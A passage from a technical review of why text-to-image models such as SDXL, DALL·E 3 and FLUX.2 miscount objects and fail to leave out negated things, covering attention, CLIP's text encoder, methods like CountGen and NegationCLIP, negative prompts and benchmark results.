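Attention isn't well suited to this, because it computes a weighted average. Suppose a region attends equally to k identical cats, each with the value v. The average is v, whether there are three cats or eight. If the region also attends equally to one patch of background with the value 0, the result is

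k/(k + 1) · v

which does depend on k. But going from two cats to three changes it by 0.083v, and going from seven to eight changes it by only 0.014v, a sixth as much. A real generator has many attention heads and layers and may use other methods, so this example doesn't prove that it can't count. It does illustrate how large numbers can be harder to tell apart than small ones.

The survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) calls the architecture fundamentally mismatched to counting because attention has no explicit step for enumerating objects. That seems too strong, since PaliGemma, a vision-language model that also relies on attention, counted the objects in GeckoNum's images correctly 68.4% of the time, and 73.3% after fine-tuning on another counting dataset. But PaliGemma's input is a finished picture, whereas a generator has to fix the number of objects while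 the picture is still mostly noise.

Vatsa and colleagues also state that counting error grows as a power of the requested number, with an exponent between 1.2 and 1.5. This can't hold for error rates over a wide range, because even with the lower exponent, a 20% error rate for two objects would become 138% for ten. The size of the miscount can grow that fast. In the Imagen model with the original CLIP, the average miscount rose from 0.23 for "two" to 7.31 for "ten", a steeper rise than an exponent of 1.5 would give.

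### Correcting the layout inside the generator

Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024), in *Make It Count*, looked for signs that SDXL keeps identical objects apart as it draws them. They examined its self-attention layers, where regions of the image exchange information. The features of two cats looked alike in most layers but differed in one, where the separation became clear about halfway through the noise schedule. SDXL therefore represents individual objects, though perhaps only after much of the layout is in place.

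Their method, CountGen, uses these features to correct the count:

1. SDXL draws the image up to the halfway point. Cross-attention to "cats" shows which regions contain cats, and a clustering algorithm divides those regions into individual animals.
2. If there are too many, the method deletes the smallest. If there are too few, a small separate network adds one outline at a time, in a place that suits the existing arrangement. A row of five kittens gets a sixth at the end, for instance.
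3. SDXL draws the image with the corrected layout as a guide. A loss pushes attention to "cats" into the outlines, and the method stops background regions from reading from the cats, so that extra cats don't appear there.

The prompts asked for two to ten objects of a single kind, and people then judged whether the images had the right number.

| Method | CoCoCount, 200 prompts | T2I-CompBench, 218 prompts |
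|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 26% | 29% |
| SDXL with "a cat and a cat and a cat" | 18% | 14% |
| DALL·E 3 | 38% | 36% |
| SDXL, guided by a random layout | 30% | 35% |
| CountGen | 54% | 48% |

CountGen doubled SDXL's accuracy on CoCoCount without changing the text encoder. This doesn't prove that CLIP had supplied the number, because CountGen takes the target from the prompt and enforces it from outside. The failures show that having the right number isn't enough if the generator can't put exactly one object in each place. The random layouts also had the right number of places, yet only about a third of the images were correct. Even with CountGen's more natural layouts, SDXL sometimes drew several objects inside one outline.

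*CountDiffusion* (2025), a different guidance method, reportedly improves counts in both SDXL and PixArt-Σ, a diffusion transformer, without retraining either model. So both the problem and at least part of the remedy extend beyond U-Net models.

### The influence of the starting noise

A given prompt produces the same embedding every time, so if one image has four cats and the next has five, the difference must come from the random noise. This is why generating several images and picking the best can work so well for counting, as it did for EPIC.

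Binyamin and colleagues found that when they kept the starting noise and changed "two cats" to "three cats", SDXL typically produced a similar arrangement. The noise apparently determines much of the arrangement, and the number word adjusts it. They used this method to make about 10,000 pairs of layouts that differed by exactly one object, then trained the network that adds outlines on those pairs. They kept only the pairs in which the count changed as intended and don't report how many they discarded, so the pairs don't show how reliably changing the number word changes the count.

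The influence of noise is compatible with either explanation of the errors. The embedding might clearly encode "four", but the generator might fail to override an arrangement that suits five objects. Or the embeddings for "four" and "five" might be so similar that the noise determines which number is drawn.

### Counting and binding a count

Losing word order can't explain why a model draws five cats for "four cats", but it could explain errors with "two cats and three dogs", where the model also has to bind each number to the right noun. Without word order, even a generator that counted perfectly could get at most half of such prompts right on average.

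GeckoNum has both kinds of prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy for each number word when the prompt has two counted nouns instead of one, in percentage points:

| Number | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Muse-B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −9.7 | −4.7 | −0.1 |
| Two | −19.2 | −32.8 | −20.7 |
| Three | −14.2 | −18.5 | −1.6 |

Much of the drop may come from having to arrange a more complicated scene, since a second noun adds more objects to the picture. Adding a color to a prompt, which makes it longer without adding objects, significantly lowered accuracy in only three of the 12 models. Adding a spatial relation to a prompt with two counted nouns lowered it in every model except DALL·E 3. Swapped numbers could also explain part of the drop. The small losses for "one" seem to fit that explanation, since a singular noun shows its number even without word order.

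Examining the wrong images would help distinguish binding errors from counting errors, because a binding error should give a noun the other noun's number, while a counting error could give it any number. Yamaki and colleagues show an image that Sana generated for "three refrigerators and two rabbits". The image has four rabbits, some merged with the refrigerators. Swapped numbers would have given three rabbits, so this looks like a failure to keep the objects separate and count them. Prompts with equal numbers, such as "two cats and two dogs", would be a useful control, because swapping the numbers wouldn't change the counts. If models do just as badly on those, binding isn't the main problem.

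## Why do models draw what they are told to leave out?

Many models draw bananas when given the prompt "a bowl of fruit without bananas". Kajić and colleagues found that image models handle the concept of zero poorly in general.

The bag-of-words explanation seems to predict this error. Suppose the generator receives only a list of the words in "a bowl of fruit without bananas". The list includes "bananas", which in training nearly always came with a picture of bananas. It also includes "without", which distinguishes it from the list for "a bowl of fruit with bananas", but nothing in a picture looks like "without". A generator can learn to use that word only from captions where it changes what the picture shows. If it has seen few of those, it will most likely draw a bowl with bananas in it.

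Losing word order matters only when the prompt names both a wanted and an unwanted thing, as in "a table with a lamp and no vase". In most negated prompts, the problem is that the negating word, such as "no", has too little effect.

### Objects, properties and relations

A prompt can deny three kinds of thing:

| What the prompt denies | Example | What a correct picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| An object | A desk without a lamp | A desk and no lamp |
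| A property | A non-red cup | A cup in another colour |
| A relation | A backpack that is not above a parking meter | Both objects in some other arrangement |

A generator could satisfy the second prompt by drawing no cup. To prevent this, *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as correct only if every named object appears.

A picture can also be right by accident. A model that ignored "non-red" completely would usually draw a cup in some other colour and pass, while one that ignored only "non-" would draw a red cup and fail.

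### How CLIP handles "not"

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice task, a model must choose the right caption for an image from four options. Some captions affirm ("This image includes A"), some negate ("This image does not include B"), and some do both. CLIP chose correctly for 39% of the COCO images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

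On another set of photographs, VOC2007, CLIP chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the errors must be systematic. Suppose the photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will choose the wrong caption because it mentions the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake, a tendency they call affirmation bias.

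They also examined the text vectors alone. For each object, they wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negative captions and plotted the captions' vectors along the directions of greatest variation. The two groups overlapped in CLIP but were clearly separate in a text-only encoder, so at least part of the weakness is in CLIP's text encoder. The plot doesn't show that CLIP loses "not" entirely, since a smaller difference could lie along other directions, and the caption-recovery test sometimes recovered the word from CLIP's vector.

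Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on about ten million web images. They used a language model to list objects that would fit each scene, an object detector to check that those objects were absent, and the language model again to add to the caption that they were missing. The table gives CLIP's scores on COCO. The retrieval score is how often the right image was among CLIP's top five results.

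| Fine-tuning | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, captions with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Captions with negation, plus multiple-choice practice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Fine-tuning on the original captions produced two-thirds of the 9.8-point gain in retrieval with negation, so most of that gain has little to do with negation. The multiple-choice score is better evidence because it improved only when the fine-tuning captions contained negation. CLIP can evidently learn to give "not" more weight without a change in its architecture, but it still got nearly half of the multiple-choice questions wrong after fine-tuning on questions of this kind.

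### How often captions say what is missing

In their survey, Vatsa and colleagues blame a "near-total absence of explicit negations" in the training data. This is plausible, because any photograph lacks countless things, and people mention an absence only when it is surprising or important. But the two papers they cite for the rarity of negation in web captions, by Hossain and colleagues (2020) and Truong and colleagues (2023), seem to be about text alone. The Hossain paper is probably the 2020 one on negation in tests of language inference that is listed in the bibliography of *TNG-CLIP* (2025).

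Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Know "No" Better*. They counted "no", "not" and "without" in the captions of three datasets used to train open versions of CLIP. At least one of these words appears in 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, 0.75% in DataComp-1B and 0.93% in LAION-2B. Many of those captions, such as "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings", don't describe something missing from the picture.

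This mismatch may matter more than the rarity of negation. LAION-400M has 2.9 million captions with a negation word, but Park and colleagues improved CLIP's handling of negation with only 229,000 image-caption pairs in which the negation was meant to be true of the picture. The comparison is only suggestive, because fine-tuning on such captions alone also has a more concentrated effect than training on a huge collection in which they are scattered.

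### A retrained encoder in an unchanged generator

Park and colleagues made their captions in two ways. The first was much like Alhamoud and colleagues' method. The second started from questions about images that had the answer "no", so the captions could also negate actions and properties, such as a dog that isn't swimming. They fine-tuned only CLIP's text encoder and called the result NegationCLIP.

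In one test, CLIP has to choose which of two parts of a photograph fits a description containing a negation, so guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning on captions with negation raised the score of the CLIP version used in Stable Diffusion v1 from 57.3% to 63.0%. Fine-tuning on the same images with their original captions raised it to 60.0%, so only about half of the improvement came from the negation.

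They then put NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL without retraining either generator, and generated five images for each of 107 prompts, such as "a man not wearing a hat". For that prompt, a visual question-answering model, mPLUG, checked whether each image showed a man without a hat.

| | Original encoder | NegationCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| SDXL | 0.308 | 0.421 |

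On simpler prompts that ask for a scene without a particular object, Stable Diffusion's success rate, as judged by an object detector, rose from 20% to 94%.

This is the most direct evidence that the text encoder causes some of the negation errors. The generators hadn't changed, so they could already draw these scenes, but CLIP's original vectors had not led them to do so. This doesn't show that the generators had learned what "without" means. They had never trained on NegationCLIP's vectors, so those vectors probably resemble ones they had trained on, perhaps the vectors for a prompt that doesn't mention the object. Some prompts that exclude what a scene normally contains, such as "a city without buildings" and "a museum without exhibits", remained difficult.

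The scores in the table are rough because mPLUG is a poor judge. Elfatairy and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels on 600 images of their own. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, mPLUG scored 16, while the best judge scored 74.

They also tested NegationCLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found almost no benefit. With one negated property or relation in the prompt, accuracy on *NegT2IBench* went from 44.1% to 44.3%, though the two runs used different guidance strengths, which may also have affected accuracy. The results are compatible if NegationCLIP mainly helps the model leave out whole objects, because *NegT2IBench* doesn't test that. It requires all the named objects to appear, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 often fails to draw them all.

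Other encoders can help with negation too. In Wang and colleagues' encoder comparison, Mistral and bge-Gemma2 handled it better than CLIP and T5.

### Negative prompts

Many image tools have a second text box, called the negative prompt, for things the user doesn't want. It works through guidance, the setting that strengthens a prompt's influence. At each denoising step, the generator estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

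ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

Here s is the guidance strength. A negative prompt n takes the place of the empty one, which gives

ε̂ = s · ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − (s − 1) · ε_θ(z_t, t, n)

For the fruit bowl, c is "a bowl of fruit" and n is "bananas". With s = 7.5, a common setting, the sampler multiplies the estimate for the fruit bowl by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the estimate for bananas. Each step therefore moves the picture towards a bowl of fruit and away from bananas.

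When this works, it shows that the generator can draw the bowl without bananas. It shows much less about the encoder, which only has to represent "bananas" as it would in any other prompt. The user supplies the negation by using the second box, and the minus sign applies it. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that the model never has to interpret a negation.

The failure on "a bowl of fruit without bananas" still has two possible explanations. The encoder may give "without" too little weight, or its vectors may record the word clearly but the generator has never learned to leave things out in response. The NegationCLIP result favours the first explanation for whole objects in Stable Diffusion, because changing only the encoder's vectors corrected many of the pictures.

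Vatsa and colleagues note that negative prompts don't guarantee that the unwanted thing will be absent. Negative prompts also apply to the whole picture, so for "a red apple beside a non-red cup", putting "red" in the negative prompt would also discourage the apple from being red. And if s is 1, the second term disappears and the negative prompt has no effect.

### Negation in newer models

Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, had 178 people judge images from DALL-E 3. One kind of prompt was "a picture of something that is NOT a potato". Almost any picture would satisfy it, so a model that ignored the phrase about the potato would nearly always pass. Yet none of the three kinds of prompt (relations, negations and numbers) reliably got more than 50% agreement that the image was right. Negation failed most often, according to the summary in *T2I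 Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026).

Larger tests need automatic judges, which have trouble with negation themselves. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *NegVQA* that 20 vision-language models did substantially worse when a question contained a negation. When Elfatairy and colleagues changed questions like "Is the bench wooden?" to "Is the bench non-wooden?", all eight judges they tested agreed less with people, by up to 18.8 points. Elfatairy's team therefore scores images with object detectors and similar tools, which don't depend on how a question is worded.

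*NegT2IBench* has 4,800 prompts. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 11 tested systems on prompts with a single statement about a property or relation, which is either positive ("a red cup") or negated ("a non-red cup"):

| Model | Text encoder | Positive (%) | Negated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1 | 44.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
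| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | Qwen3 | 72.8 | 29.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Mistral | 76.3 | 42.6 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None separate | 55.2 | 54.8 |

Using a language model as the encoder doesn't solve the problem. FLUX.2-klein-9B, which has one, is second-best in this table on positive statements but worst on negated ones. The last column doesn't reliably rank the models by how well they handle negation, though, because a model that often gets a requested colour or position wrong will sometimes avoid a forbidden one by accident. This may be why Stable Diffusion 1.5 does better on negated statements than on positive ones.

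Colour is the clearest case. Accuracy fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". If the models had ignored "non-red", most of the cups would have come out in other colours and passed. If they had ignored only "non-", they would have drawn a red cup about 85% of the time and passed at most 15% of the time. The actual score is much closer to 15%, so naming a colour usually seems to make the models draw it, even after "non-".

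Negation lowered accuracy less for relations, but that isn't good evidence that models understand "not above" better than "non-red". For "near" and "far", accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%, but it had less room to fall because the models got these relations wrong more than half the time even without a negation. For "in front of" and "behind", negated statements scored slightly higher, but more than half of the passes came from images where the judge couldn't tell which object was in front.

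Gautam and colleagues used a much larger set of paired prompts, which also covers missing objects. People checked a sample of the images from FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image-2512. What the prompt ruled out was still visible in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts.

In all three open models tested, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, negation had the most effect when an ordinary word expressed it, such as "dirty" for "not clean". It had less effect with prefixes, as in "unlit", and usually least with "no" or "not". FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image left out the tiger when the prompt said it was "absent" from a jungle clearing, but all three models drew an ambulance when the prompt began "There is not an ambulance on the road". This fits the data explanation, because a word like "dirty" describes something visible and a generator can learn it from ordinary captions.

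Closed models did better but still often failed. Gautam and colleagues' automatic score takes the judged presence of the unwanted thing under the positive prompt and subtracts its presence under the negated one, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no change. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. These scores probably understate success, since human raters judged 6.2% of the prompt pairs in their sample fully successful, compared with 0.5% for the automatic judge.

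Gautam and colleagues also stress that models almost never reverse a negation, meaning that they draw an object only when told not to. This is less informative than it sounds, because a reversal requires the model to fail on the positive prompt, and their judge gave a low score to fewer than 1% of the images from positive prompts. A third prompt that doesn't mention the object would be a more useful comparison, because it would show whether negating the object makes it more likely to appear than not mentioning it. Elfatairy and colleagues leave such a control for future work.

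The newest closed models may have largely solved the simple cases. In *LogicVal* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro-Image perfectly satisfied most templates about objects and their properties. GPT-Image-2 scored 1.0 on a negated template with two attributes and 0.4 on the positive version, but with a single attribute it scored higher on the positive version. The reported scores are multiples of 0.2, so each may be based on only five images. Prompts that combine requirements remain difficult. Gemini-3-Pro-Image scored 1.0 on most plain counting templates, but 0.4 to 0.6 on four of the six that added a relation, including all three with a negation.

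### Rewriting the negation away

A language model can remove the unwanted object from the prompt before the image model receives it, as in LLM-grounded diffusion, an earlier method that Park and colleagues describe. Given "a panda in a forest without flowers", the language model passes on only the panda and the forest, with a layout for the picture. This method succeeded every time on the same simple prompts where plain Stable Diffusion succeeded 20% of the time. The layout may have helped, but the difference suggests that plain Stable Diffusion drew the unwanted objects mostly because the prompt named them.

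A rewriter can also remove negation from properties and relations, by turning "a non-red cup" into "a blue cup" or "not above" into "below". The text encoder and generator then don't have to process a negation, so a high score for such a system doesn't show how well they would handle one. Results from closed models are therefore hard to interpret, since outsiders usually can't see which text reaches the encoder.

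Deleting the unwanted word from the prompt isn't always enough. "A bowl of fruit" may still produce bananas, because bowls of fruit often contain them. A good rewriter would have to name the fruit to include, as in "a bowl of apples, pears and grapes".
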